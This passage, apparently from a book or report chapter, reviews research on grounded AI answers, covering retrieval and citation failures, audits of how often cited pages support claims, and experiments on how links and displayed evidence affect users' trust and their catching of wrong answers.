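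Experiments in which 30% to 50% of the answers are wrong therefore probably exaggerate how many errors people catch in everyday use. Comparisons between displays should be more reliable. In the invented example, suppose that rare errors raise c by 0.8 in every group and leave d′ unchanged. Users of display B would then catch 45% of wrong answers instead of 75%, and users with no display would catch 21% instead of 50%. B's advantage would barely change, from 25 points to 24, but the 75% from the experiment would be far too high as a prediction of everyday use. The advantage could also shrink if people stop looking at a display that rarely signals a problem, which a short experiment would not reveal.

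Practice rounds need care for the same reason. In a field experiment on a medical labelling platform, Epping and colleagues kept cancerous cells at 20% of the unlabelled images. They varied how common these cells were in the images that came with feedback, and whether people gave a yes-or-no label or a probability. Workers missed fewer cancerous cells when half of the feedback images were cancerous than when a fifth were. A practice round full of wrong answers could therefore make participants more alert to errors for the rest of a test.

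One solution is to run the test twice. The first version has equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so it can measure discrimination with fewer judgments and compare several displays. The second has a realistic error rate and measures how many errors people catch with the best of those displays. If 5% of answers are wrong, getting 384 judgments of wrong answers requires 7,680 judgments in each group. Each group could have 384 people who each see 20 answers, one of them wrong. The wrong answer would vary from person to person, and nobody would be told how many errors to expect.

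## Grounding answers in retrieved documents

Grounding, which engineers also call retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), is meant to reduce the number of wrong answers and give readers pages to check the rest against. But a grounded system has more steps than a model working alone, and an error at any of them usually still reaches the reader as fluent prose with links.

### From the question to the citation

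*Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines* (Mochizuki, Komatsu and colleagues, 2025) describes the process formally. A language model turns the user's question into several search queries, and a search engine returns the top-ranked pages for each. The system condenses those pages into summaries. The model then writes an answer from the summaries and attaches a set of sources, possibly empty, to each sentence.

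The first step, rewriting the query, fails when the system searches for something other than what the user meant. Popular Science gives the example of a request for Chicago attractions that suit elderly tourists and cost less than $10, which Google's Gemini can split into several smaller searches. If none of them includes the price limit, the answer may list attractions that cost too much, and the reader has no reason to suspect the searches. Venkit, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Search Engines in the AI Era*, watched 21 specialists put questions to Google and to one of three answer engines. Some complained that the engine assumed the most likely context for a question instead of asking. A system may also skip the search and answer from its training, and missing links may be the only sign that it did so.

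Retrieval fails when the system misses the text that holds the answer. In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) built a system that splits documents into passages and searches those, then traced its errors to the steps that caused them. When they asked why the Philippines is prone to typhoons, the best passage explained that the country faces the Pacific, where 60% of the world's typhoons form. But the passage referred only to "the country", so the search scored it as barely relevant. The system answered that the causes were location, climate and topography, which is vague but not false, and only someone who already knew the better answer would notice what was missing. In another case, the split between two passages removed the words that named a travel company's new platform, and the system replied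 that the platform was "not specified". This second failure does less harm because readers can see that they need to look elsewhere.

Next, a ranking model reorders the retrieved passages, and the system passes on only the highest-ranked ones. Leung and colleagues asked a system which of two defendants had received the longer prison sentence. It had retrieved the passage giving one defendant's sentence as eight years but ranked it too low to use. It answered that the other defendant, who got four years, had the longer sentence, and added that the context did not mention the first defendant's. A careful reader would see from this that the comparison was missing a figure. In another case, the system answered that a retailer's shares trade on the New York Stock Exchange, with no sign that the documents did not contain the answer. The top-ranked passages mentioned New York for other reasons.

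The text that reaches the model may be a summary or an excerpt, and it may have lost a date or a condition that limited the original statement. It may also contain too much material. When Leung and colleagues' system was asked what system a cleaning company used to safeguard its assets, it received long passages about business risks and answered with the company's "risk management framework", although the documents didn't contain the answer. Readers of a web answer usually see links to whole pages, so they can't tell which parts the model received.

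A system can also introduce errors when it writes an answer from the retrieved text. One question asked how much a company had raised in December 2018. The retrieved text covered that year but didn't mention fundraising, and the system took this to mean that the company had raised nothing. In another answer, the model added two figures that it should have kept separate, and reported that a company's liabilities had fallen by $50 million when they had fallen by $30 million. Readers can spot some of these errors from the answer alone. For example, one answer said that a company had changed its board earlier than another, but dated the first company's change to December and the second's to October of the same year.

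Finally, the system attaches citations. All 21 specialists in Venkit and colleagues' study found citations that misrepresented the source or did not support the sentence, and 18 found important claims with no citation. Thirteen noticed sources that the engine listed but never cited, and 12 found separately numbered sources with the same content. These figures count the people who reported each problem, so they don't show how often it occurred. The engines displayed an average of 4.3 sources per answer and cited 3.0. A row of links looks to the reader like several independent confirmations, even if two of them lead to copies of one article.

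### Truth, support and use

Suppose an answer states that Kampala is the capital of Uganda and links to a page. The statement may be true or false, the page may or may not state it (the question of support), and the model may have taken it from the page or from its training.

Truth, support from the cited source, and the model's actual use of that source can occur in any combination. One of the specialists in Venkit and colleagues' study recognised a statement as true but could not find it in the cited source. Google's advice on eating rocks was supported by a source, but that source was a joke. If the model knew about Kampala from training and then attached a page that happens to confirm what it said, the citation is correct but unfaithful, in the terminology of *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026). Readers can check support by opening the page and truth by consulting other evidence,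 but they can't check what the model used, because the answer would read the same either way.

To investigate this, van Dort and Heuss looked inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. They ran each question twice, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one, and told the model to cite only information from the document. They then copied internal values from one run into the other, one location at a time. For each copy they measured how far the model moved towards opening a citation instead of ending the sentence:

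score = (patched − irrelevant) ÷ (relevant − irrelevant)

Each term is the model's preference for the opening bracket of a citation over a full stop. "Patched" is the irrelevant run with the copied values. A score of 1 means copying fully restored the citation, and 0 means it had no effect.

An early layer of the network marked names that occur in both the document and the question, such as "Uganda". Changing the internal values at that name in the question was enough to restore or break the citation, even though the question's wording stayed the same. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences on the citation, as it should have been if the citation recorded where the answer came from. Amplifying the components involved in citing restored more than 90% of missing citations, with a negligible effect on whether the answers were right.

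The model may therefore cite a page because the page is about Uganda, whether or not the model got the capital's name from it. The experiment tested one small model on single-fact questions, so larger models may cite differently.

Where the model got a claim matters little to a reader who opens the linked page and finds the claim there. It matters more for the many links that nobody opens. If the model links to a page because the names match, the link is weak evidence that the page contains the claim.

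### How often cited pages support the answer

In an early audit, *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), Liu, Zhang and Liang had people check the output of four answer engines. Citations fully supported only about half of the sentences, and about a quarter of the citations failed to support the sentence they accompanied. The first result is worse partly because it counts sentences with no citation as unsupported.

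Recent audits cover far more text and use a language model as the judge. In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) asked four assistants about 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked. Xu and colleagues measured how often summaries appear for trending Google queries and checked their claims. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations.

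| | Answers examined | Judge | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Zhang and Liang | Four answer engines, 2023 | People | About half of sentences |
| Vykopal and colleagues | GPT-5 in ChatGPT, second half of 2025 | Llama 3.3 70B | 84.5% of factual claims |
| Xu and colleagues | Google AI Overviews, March and April 2026 | Grok 4.1 Fast | 89.0% of claims |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Google AI Overviews on health, September 2026 | HallOumi, corrected for its errors | 56.7% of cited statements |

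Xu and colleagues split 7,491 Google summaries into 98,020 claims, about 13 per summary, and compared each claim with the text of the cited pages. The pages supported 89.0% of the claims. No cited page mentioned 7.0% of them, a cited page contradicted 2.7%, and the cited pages disagreed with one another about 1.4%. One summary said that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, while its own source explained that the spacecraft would only loop around it. The widely reported figure of 11% is the share of claims that lacked support, although Popular Science described it as 11% of results. At least one unsupported claim appeared in 58% of the summaries.

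The 11% rate could be too high. Xu and colleagues did not collect pages from social media and video sites, and if those pages supported every doubtful claim in the summaries that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather summaries also looked unsupported because the forecast pages had changed by the time the researchers read them. But the test was lenient in other ways, because a claim passed if any page cited in the summary supported it, even loosely. A reader who followed only the link beside a sentence might find more failures. The judging model seems reliable, since it matched human labels on 98 of 100 sampled verdicts.

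The health audit's results were much worse. HallOumi, a model built to check text against source documents, classified 47.1% of statements with a citation and readable pages as supported. It was stricter than human checkers, and correcting for this raised the estimate to 56.7% (95% confidence interval 45% to 69%). Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. In one unsupported case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor about a child's bumped head, and the summary advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

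In Xu and colleagues' data, health had the highest support rate, at 94.8% of claims. Agnoli and colleagues rightly suggest that their questions were harder, since these averaged 44 words and many came from long conversations. But difficulty probably explains only a small part of the gap. In Agnoli and colleagues' health audit, support fell only from 52% on the simplest questions to 46% on the most complex, and restricting the analysis to short, single questions did not change the main conclusions. The two studies also used different judges and rules, and Google may have changed its system between April and September. Xu and colleagues had only 74 health summaries, all from trending searches. Until someone runs both methods on the same summaries, neither figure can be taken as the support rate for health answers.

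### The quality of the sources

A claim supported by its cited page can still be false if the page is unreliable. Vykopal and colleagues rated the websites that each assistant cited, mainly with Media Bias/Fact Check, a database that grades news outlets. Of the sources with a rating, GPT-5 cited credible ones 71.4% of the time and low-credibility ones 2.0% of the time, with the rest in between. For Perplexity, an answer engine, the shares were 86.3% and 0.7%. These percentages describe sources, so the GPT-5 figure does not mean that three answers in ten were wrong, as Popular Science also points out. Even with a low-credibility share of 2.0%, 15% of GPT-5's conversations included at least one disinformation site, because it cited about 20 sources per conversation.

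The wording of a question made only a small difference. GPT-5's credible share was 69.9% when the prompt came from someone who already believed the false claim and 72.8% when it came from someone checking it. In the roughly one-tenth of conversations where GPT-5 automatically switched to a slower reasoning mode, the share was 85.8%. Those conversations were not chosen at random, so the reasoning may not be what improved the sources.

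Ratings of this kind are open to dispute. *Stop using Media Bias/Fact Check in research* (2026) opposes using the database at all, and a grade for a whole outlet is weak evidence about a particular page. Coverage is also limited. When *The Rise of AI Search* used the database to compare sources, it found ratings for only 18.7% of the domains that AI Overviews cited.

Whether grounded answers use better sources than ordinary search depends on which search results they are compared with. Xu and colleagues gave the sources of AI Overviews an average score of 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.61 for the full first page of results. But the top three results scored slightly higher than the summaries' sources for the same queries. Agnoli and colleagues found that, for health pages, the top five results did slightly better than the summaries' sources on four of six criteria, including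 whether a page names a qualified author. Someone who used to read only the first few links therefore gets no better sources from the summaries, and may get slightly worse ones.

Some cited pages are written by language models. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and ran the cited pages through Pangram, a detector of AI-written text. Pangram classified about 16% of the sources as AI-generated. Detectors make mistakes, and an AI-written page may be accurate. But if one model's error gets onto a web page, another model can retrieve the page, repeat the error and cite the page as support.

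Other pages come from people with something to promote. In Mochizuki and colleagues' test of political questions, about 30% of citations led to sites where anyone can publish after registering, such as Reddit or a personal blog. The answers tended to reflect these pages less closely than others, and the test did not include an attempt to plant false information. A trial by NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, used real falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, reports that popular chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and were better than search engines at not spreading them uncritically, while AI summaries above search results did worse. Systems that retrieve from the open web do not necessarily repeat the falsehoods they find, but some avoid doing so much better than others.

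### When the retrieved text is insufficient

If the documents don't contain the answer, a grounded system should decline to give one. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sorted test questions by whether the retrieved text was enough to answer them. Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, leading models of 2024, did very well when the text was sufficient, but often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining when it wasn't. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) found the same weakness in newer models, many of which filled gaps in the evidence with plausible material that wasn't in the documents. Some models also declined questions that the text did answer.

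Those results show that models answer when the evidence is poor, but not that the poor evidence causes them to answer. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tests the cause more directly by giving three small models the same questions with different documents. All three had explicit instructions to abstain when the text did not support an answer. When the answer was missing from the text, they answered at most 3% of the time. When the text included a fluent passage supporting a wrong answer, they answered between 13.6% and 74.3% of the time, depending on the model and the set of questions. Of those answers, 63% repeated the passage's wrong answer and only 3% were correct.

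Retrieved text can also be accurate and relevant but too general. *CLADE* (2026) tested models on biomedical questions that asked for a specific item, using passages that named only the item's family. The models guessed at a specific answer, and none gave the exact one in free-form responses. A reader who opened the cited page would find the right subject and family, and could easily mistake that for confirmation of the specific answer.

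A small model with clear instructions can therefore recognise when evidence is missing, but text that resembles an answer misleads it. Larger models may handle misleading passages better, but Joren and colleagues' results suggest that size alone does not solve the problem. When a model grounds its answer in retrieved pages, it can build an explanation from pages that are only loosely relevant, such as those about badgers.

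### Fewer errors, but better disguised

The argument for grounding answers in retrieved documents is that it reduces the number of wrong answers. The documents supply recent facts and private information that the model could not have learned in training. Even incomplete documents can help. Joren and colleagues identified questions that a model got wrong on its own but right when given text that did not fully answer them. The objection is that readers may be more willing to accept the remaining errors because they come with sources.

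Grounding can reduce errors while its links make users more likely to accept the errors that remain. The net effect depends on the share of all answers that are both wrong and accepted, which is the error rate multiplied by the share of wrong answers that users accept. For example, if a hypothetical system is wrong 10% of the time without grounding and users accept half of its errors, they accept 50 wrong answers per 1,000. If grounding halves the error rate but its links raise acceptance of wrong answers to 80%, users accept 40 per 1,000, which is an improvement. If grounding only reduces the error rate to 8%, with the same 80% acceptance, they accept 64, which is worse than without grounding.

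Acceptance can't exceed 100%, which limits the possible damage. In the example, cutting the error rate to 5% or below leaves users no worse off, however persuasive the links are. The more credulous users are to begin with, the stronger the case for grounding. Any reduction in errors would help users like those in the car experiment who acted on a wrong reply without checking it. Careful readers have more to lose because they already reject most errors.

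The health audit casts some doubt on the benefit. Agnoli and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade each summary against criteria that physicians had written for that question. Summaries with better-supported statements were no more accurate or complete than the rest (the correlation was 0.01), and summaries without citations scored about the same as those with them. In this data, weak support did not indicate a poor summary. One reason is that 89% of the accuracy points that summaries lost were for missing content, such as an omitted warning, which a reader may not notice even after checking every sentence against its source.

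Agnoli and colleagues suggest several possible explanations, including that the sources may be out of date, that the model may rely mostly on its training, or that the system may add links after writing the answer. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations. The data also can't show what grounding contributes, because that would require the same model's answers to the same questions without retrieval.

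Few user studies have tested whether people reject more errors when an answer is grounded than when it is not. The car experiment compared an ungrounded model with a search engine, and Venkit and colleagues compared grounded answer engines with Google, so neither tested this. Other research has found that citations make people trust an answer more, but that finding is about the links rather than the retrieval behind them.

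A proper test would need at least three groups: one reading a model's answers without retrieval, one reading the same model's grounded answers with the links removed, and one reading the grounded answers with links. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of the better text, and comparing the last two would show the effect of the links. Without the second group, people might accept fewer errors only because the model made fewer, even if the links made each remaining error harder to reject.

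## Adding citations

The links a grounded system adds to an answer can help readers catch an error or make them more likely to accept it. Experiments have found evidence of both effects, and some results seem to contradict each other.

### Markers, names and lists

*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) catalogued how nine chatbots displayed their sources in July 2025. All nine placed citations within the text. Six also listed sources in a sidebar, five in a footer and two in a header. Five used numbered markers, seven showed icons and eight showed web addresses. In seven, hovering over a citation opened a preview. Claude returned exactly ten sources every time, which suggests a fixed setting. ChatGPT averaged 9.5 and DeepSeek 2.1.

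The placement and format of citations affect how much work it takes to check an answer. A marker after a sentence shows which page should support that sentence. If the sources appear only in a list at the end, a reader who doubts one date may have to search every page on the list. Readers have to point at or click a bare number to learn anything about the source, but they can judge the source at a glance, rightly or wrongly, if the citation shows a name such as "World Health Organization".

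He and Liu (2025), in *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, compared four chatbot layouts. They asked 394 people in the United States to use a chatbot to research a disputed question, such as whether the country should provide universal health care, and to write a short essay. One group saw no sources. The others saw the title, website and a short excerpt for each source, in a different place for each group.

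| Layout | Where the source details appeared | Pointer movements over sources, per person | Clicks, per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsible list | Behind a button | 3.8 | 0.85 |
| Hover card | In a pop-up when the user pointed at a marker | 5.2 | 0.32 |
| Footer | Below each reply | 26.7 | Between 0.32 and 0.85 |
| Sidebar | Next to the matching text | 24.0 | Between 0.32 and 0.85 |

The footer and sidebar drew far more pointer movement, although some of it was probably accidental because the cards took up more of the screen. Participants rarely clicked in any layout, and they clicked least where a pop-up already showed an excerpt. The sidebar was the only layout that shifted participants' opinions towards the claim under discussion more than having no sources did. The questions had no agreed answer, so the experiment can't show whether that shift was towards the truth.

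### Higher trust, even with bad links

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 4,927 people who matched the US adult population in age, gender and ethnicity. Each person read Google's AI answers to nine queries. Five were about policy debates, such as whether gun control leads to more or less crime. The other four were about inflation policy, jobs replaced by AI, adult vaccines and the harms of climate change. Participants rated each answer on seven-point scales for accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness, which the researchers averaged into a trust score. They also rated their willingness to share the answer with a friend.

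The 785 people who saw reference links trusted the answers 0.09 points more on average than the 814 who saw the same text without links, and were 0.12 points more willing to share them. Chance is unlikely to explain either difference, but both are small. If one person in eleven raised their trust rating by one point, the average would rise by 0.09.

Li and Aral also put bad links into some of the answers. Trust in those answers was only 0.02 points lower, which could be chance, and they conclude that links raise trust even when the links are invalid or invented. Their test supports a narrower conclusion, because they replaced just one link in an answer and left any others intact. In five of the seven queries, the replacement was a dead link, and in the other two it led to an irrelevant page. Readers who didn't open that link saw almost the same screen as everyone else. Readers who did open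 it learned that one reference was bad, but not that the answer was wrong. The experiment shows that people overlook a bad link among good ones, but not how they would treat an answer whose links were all invented.

This comparison excludes two queries because Google's own answers to them were faulty. The answer about fighting inflation included higher government spending and lower taxes, which are remedies for deflation, and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Users could have spotted the error from the source's title alone, yet this was one of only three queries on which links clearly raised trust.

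The same experiment tested coloured highlighting. Participants were told that green marked statements for which Google had found similar content, and that orange marked statements for which it had found conflicting content or nothing relevant. Highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points on average, and trust was 0.34 points lower for answers with only orange than for answers with both colours. Li and Aral report that highlighting lowers trust whether the system's confidence is high or low. But no participant saw green alone, and the estimates suggest that using both colours barely lowered trust. If about half of the highlighted answers had only orange, trust fell by about 0.33 points for those answers and by almost nothing for the two-colour answers. Some loss of trust was also appropriate, because the researchers had put orange on claims for which they found conflicting evidence online.

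A cue with no factual basis also affected trust scores. Some answers showed a randomly generated percentage of users who had supposedly found the information helpful. Low percentages reduced trust by 0.21 points compared with high ones, more than twice the effect of the links.

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) varied the number and relevance of links. Each of the 303 participants typed ten questions of their own, and GPT-4 answered in up to three sentences. The study's website then searched Google for pages that matched the answer and added links to none of them, the top one or the top five as numbered markers. Some participants instead saw links from other people's questions.

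Average trust was 7.73 out of 10 with no links, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could be due to chance. After adjusting for participants' backgrounds, links added 0.39 points, but 0.27 of that disappeared when the links were random, so participants seem to have noticed to some extent whether links were relevant. Ding and colleagues say that even random links raise trust, but this depends on the remaining 0.13 points, which they did not test separately.

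The analysis also treats ten ratings from one person as ten independent observations. If ratings by the same person had a correlation of 0.3, the usual correction would nearly double the standard errors. The gain from links would still be statistically significant, but the penalty for random links would not.

Ding and colleagues counted a check whenever someone moved the pointer over a citation marker, which displayed the page's web address. People checked 193 of the 1,976 answers with links. At least one check was made by 59 of the 101 participants with five links, compared with 24 of the 96 with one link. People had less trust in the answers they checked. Suspicious readers may be more likely to check, or checking may make readers suspicious, and the data can't separate the two. When people checked random links, their average trust was 7.55, about the same as with no links at all. They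 did not trust the chatbot any less on later questions.

People also favour answers with more links when they choose between AI products. *Search Arena* (2025) analysed users' preferences between responses from language models that could search the web. Citations that supported their claims made a response more popular (coefficient 0.29), and irrelevant citations did so almost as much (0.27). Citations that contradicted their claims had no significant effect. A company that tuned its product to win such comparisons would have a reason to add links whether or not they supported the text.

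Interviews help explain why. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 students use Microsoft's Copilot in a web browser. In most cases, the students believed information because it had citations, especially if it sounded plausible. One said they would not open the cited site if the answer contained what they needed, because "I don't want to spend more time on it". Seymour and colleagues suggest that students bring this habit from academic papers, where they expect a citation to support the sentence before it. The study included only 20 people from one university, so it can't show how common the habit is.

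### Better decisions with clickable sources

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) measured what people decided as well as what they thought. Its 308 participants each answered eight two-choice factual questions using replies from a fictional AI called Theta. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Theta was wrong on half of the questions. Some replies contained only the answer, and others added an explanation, three clickable sources or both. The sources were real pages on the right subject and were mostly accurate.

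The acceptance rates below come from the experiment, and the values of d′ and c follow from them.

| Theta's reply | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | 0.61 |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | 0.86 |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | 0.79 |

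When people saw only the answer, d′ was negative because the wrong answers to these questions sounded more plausible than the right ones. Sources raised d′ by almost 0.5 and barely changed c, so they helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The standard error of such a difference is about 0.15, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. Even with sources, people accepted more than two-thirds of the wrong answers.

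Explanations mainly raised c, meaning that people accepted more answers, both right and wrong. They were also less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. When replies already had an explanation, adding sources cut acceptance of wrong answers only from 82.8% to 76.9%, and d′ rose by about 0.27, which could be due to chance. Real products nearly always explain their answers, so sources may help less in an ordinary chatbot than the comparison without explanations suggests.

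An explanation can also reveal an error. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil was followed by populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions arose by accident in three questions, so differences between the questions may explain part of the gap.

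Most participants, 189 of the 308, never clicked a source. When Theta was wrong and offered sources, people who opened at least one gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who opened none. When it offered no sources, people were right 19.5% of the time. When Theta was right, the corresponding figures were 81.7%, 74.8% and 72.7%. Clicking was voluntary, so some of the difference may be because careful people were more likely to click. Even people who opened a source failed to give the right answer nearly two-thirds of the time when Theta was wrong.

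### Why the results differ

The findings may differ because Li and Aral and Ding and colleagues collected ratings, while Kim and colleagues collected both ratings and decisions. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding sources raised people's rating of how well it had justified the answer from 2.81 to 3.90 out of 7, but lowered acceptance of the answer by ten percentage points. If Kim and colleagues had collected only ratings, their experiment would have appeared to confirm that links make people trust wrong answers.

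Users' accuracy ratings can nevertheless be sensitive to errors. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) reports two online experiments with a data-analysis chatbot whose citations opened a window showing the steps and results behind a claim. Participants tended to rate correct claims as more accurate, and incorrect claims as less accurate, with these citations than with no explanation. Whether a study measures ratings or decisions therefore can't be the whole explanation.

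The subject of the questions might also matter, since Li and Aral used policy debates and Kim and colleagues used trivia. But links clearly raised trust on only one of Li and Aral's five policy debates, the one about civilian oversight of police, and on two of their other four queries. If people responded more to links on policy questions, the effect should have been more common among the policy debates. Each query also had only a small share of the data, so the lack of a clear effect on any one query is weak evidence. Ding and colleagues found no difference in how often people checked links on political, factual and complex questions.

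A more convincing difference is whether users could settle the question by opening a link. Anyone who opened a population table could work out whether two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, and the data chatbot's citations linked directly to the relevant calculation. By contrast, no single page can settle whether gun control reduces crime, and a dead link is poor evidence against an answer that has other references. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, participants who checked a citation saw only a web address, which can show that a source is irrelevant but rarely that an answer is false.

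Visible links probably raise people's opinion of any answer, while links that can settle the question probably also help the minority who open them to reject wrong answers. No single experiment has tested this, and the existing studies differ in both their links and their measures. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) propose a suitable experiment, which would pair right and wrong answers with sources that support them, contradict them or only share their topic, and would include answers with no sources.

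### From a link to a rejected answer

A citation exposes an error only if the reader opens it, the source reveals the error and the reader notices. The chance of all three is a product:

P(error exposed) = P(reader opens the source) × P(source reveals the error) × P(reader notices)

The second and third probabilities are each conditional on the previous step having happened. With invented values of 0.10, 0.70 and 0.80, the product is 0.056, so citations would expose 5.6% of errors. For the other 94.4%, readers would see a link but not notice the error.

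Kim and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison with real behaviour. Participants opened a source for 25% of the wrong answers that came with sources. If we assume that without sources these people would have been right 19.5% of the time, like everyone else, then opening a source corrected about 21.7% of the answers they would otherwise have got wrong. Together, these figures suggest that providing sources corrected only about 5.4% of such errors (0.25 × 0.217), even though the sources were better than many that real products cite.

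Checking a citation exposes some kinds of error but not others. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) examined language models that sometimes gave out-of-date answers despite having searched the web. When the answer was out of date, 27 of the 33 citations attached to the claim were unfaithful to their source, compared with 6 of 694 when it was current. A reader who opened the link behind an outdated answer would therefore usually have found a mismatch. But when the error comes from the source itself, as with Google's advice on eating rocks, the cited page appears to confirm it. The overall support rates in audits of AI summaries don't measure how often checking a citation would expose an error, because they combine right and wrong answers.

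Readers can also miss a visible mismatch between an answer and its cited source. One student in Seymour and colleagues' study asked Copilot about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme. Copilot cited a site named after sage and thyme that offers training in talking to people in distress. The student took the ".org" address and a mention of the National Health Service as signs of quality, and noticed the problem only after the interviewer asked what the site was about. The student still thought the answer was correct because it sounded logical, but began to doubt it.

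In an experiment by Chanda and colleagues, 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, then saw an AI's answer and the passages it cited, with relevant sentences highlighted. They had to judge whether each passage supported the AI's answer before they could keep or change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

In 48 cases, the physician started with the right answer and the AI was wrong. In 25 of these, the physician judged that no passage supported the AI, and 23 of the 25 kept their own answer. In the other 23 cases, the physician thought at least one passage supported the AI, and only eight kept the right answer. So even though they had to read the passages, physicians both dismissed the cited evidence and kept the right answer in 23 of the 48 cases, or 48%. The last two steps in the invented example come to 56%, which looks too high for ordinary readers.

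These cases are too few for precise estimates. The physicians also saw the AI's answer before judging the passages, so those who already doubted it may have read the evidence more critically. Chanda and colleagues conclude that displaying citations made wrong answers look well grounded. That may be true, but every physician saw citations, so we can't tell from this experiment how many would have changed their answers without them.

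Design changes affect different steps of the chain. The values below are again invented, except for the ratio used to set the opening rate for five links. That ratio comes from Ding and colleagues' data, where people with five links were 2.3 times as likely to check at least one.

| Design | Opens | Reveals | Notices | Errors exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 5.6% |
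| More prominent link that doubles opening | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 11.2% |
| Marker after each claim instead of a list at the end | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 6.8% |
| Link to the exact passage | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 6.7% |
| Preview card with a short excerpt | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 6.4% |
| Five links, only one of which can expose the error | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.80 | 2.6% |

A marker after each claim helps readers open the right page, and a link to the exact passage saves them from searching that page. But if only 10% of readers open the source, citations would expose only 10% of errors, even if the sources were perfect and those readers were fully attentive. A preview card reaches more readers but shows them less of the source, so its value depends on whether the excerpt includes the sentence that contradicts the answer. Extra links can do harm. If a claim has five links and only one leads to a page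 that reveals the error, a reader who opens one at random will probably miss it.

We can also use the chain to weigh the errors that citations expose against the reassurance that links provide. Suppose that without citations users accept half of all wrong answers, and that citations expose 5.6% of errors, which users then reject. If seeing a link raises acceptance of the remaining errors from 50% to 53%, the benefit disappears, since 53% of 94.4% is about 50%. With any larger rise, users accept more wrong answers than they would without citations. Kim and colleagues' participants showed no such rise. They accepted 75.8% of wrong answers when they opened no source, compared with 80.5% when Theta offered no sources, although people who chose not to click may have differed from the rest.

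## Showing the evidence beside the claim

Most readers never open a citation, so an answer system can show the evidence on the same screen as the claim. It can display the whole source document, a few passages or a quotation from it, or an explanation in which a language model argues that the answer is right. A passage is shorter than the document, and an explanation is usually shorter still, but in both cases software has chosen what the reader sees.

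In the car experiment, a person with the full specification sheet could have compared the 4Runner's cargo space with the seats up and with the seats down. A short passage would have exposed the error only if it included the label identifying which figure was which. An explanation might have repeated the wrong figure along with the arithmetic.

### A whole article, three paragraphs or an explanation

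Irons and colleagues compared all three options in an experiment on articles about threatened animals. Each participant judged 15 answers, five per article. One wrong answer placed a Scottish study in Alberta, Canada. For the passages, a standard search formula picked the three paragraphs whose words best matched the answer and its topic.

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | Model's explanation |
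|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgment | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Wrong answers accepted (calculated) | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Right answers accepted (calculated) | 91% | 84% | 98% |

The acceptance rates are the earlier estimates, based on each group's averages. Explanations saved the most time, but they mostly made people more willing to accept answers, whether right or wrong.

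People with explanations did worse but were about as confident as the others, with average confidence at 4.1 or 4.2 out of 5 in every group. The paragraphs and the explanations reduced reported workload by about the same amount. Despite its instructions, the model sometimes generated explanations of why a wrong answer was wrong, and the researchers left those in. Participants still accepted most of the wrong answers.

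Suppose someone has to check 100 answers, five of them wrong, and behaves as these participants did. If shown paragraphs instead of explanations, they would take about 13 minutes longer, catch two more errors and reject 13 more correct answers. That trade-off isn't worthwhile for film trivia but probably is for medical records.

Accuracy also depended on the type of answer. For single facts, such as where a study took place, it was about the same in all three groups. For lists and summaries that drew on several parts of the article, it was lower overall, and clearly lower with explanations than with the full article. It also looked lower with paragraphs than with the article, although that difference could be chance (p = 0.08). People with explanations accepted more of these complex answers than the other groups did, while people with paragraphs accepted fewer than those with the article.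 Irons and colleagues speculate that people rejected an answer when the paragraphs were not enough to confirm it. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it needs repeating.

Irons and colleagues relate their results to older research on automation, which found that automating the search for information tends to help operators, while automating the decision makes them complacent. Showing three paragraphs leaves the decision to the reader, whereas the explanations they tested came with a recommendation. An explanation that gave evidence without a recommendation might do less harm, but they did not test one.

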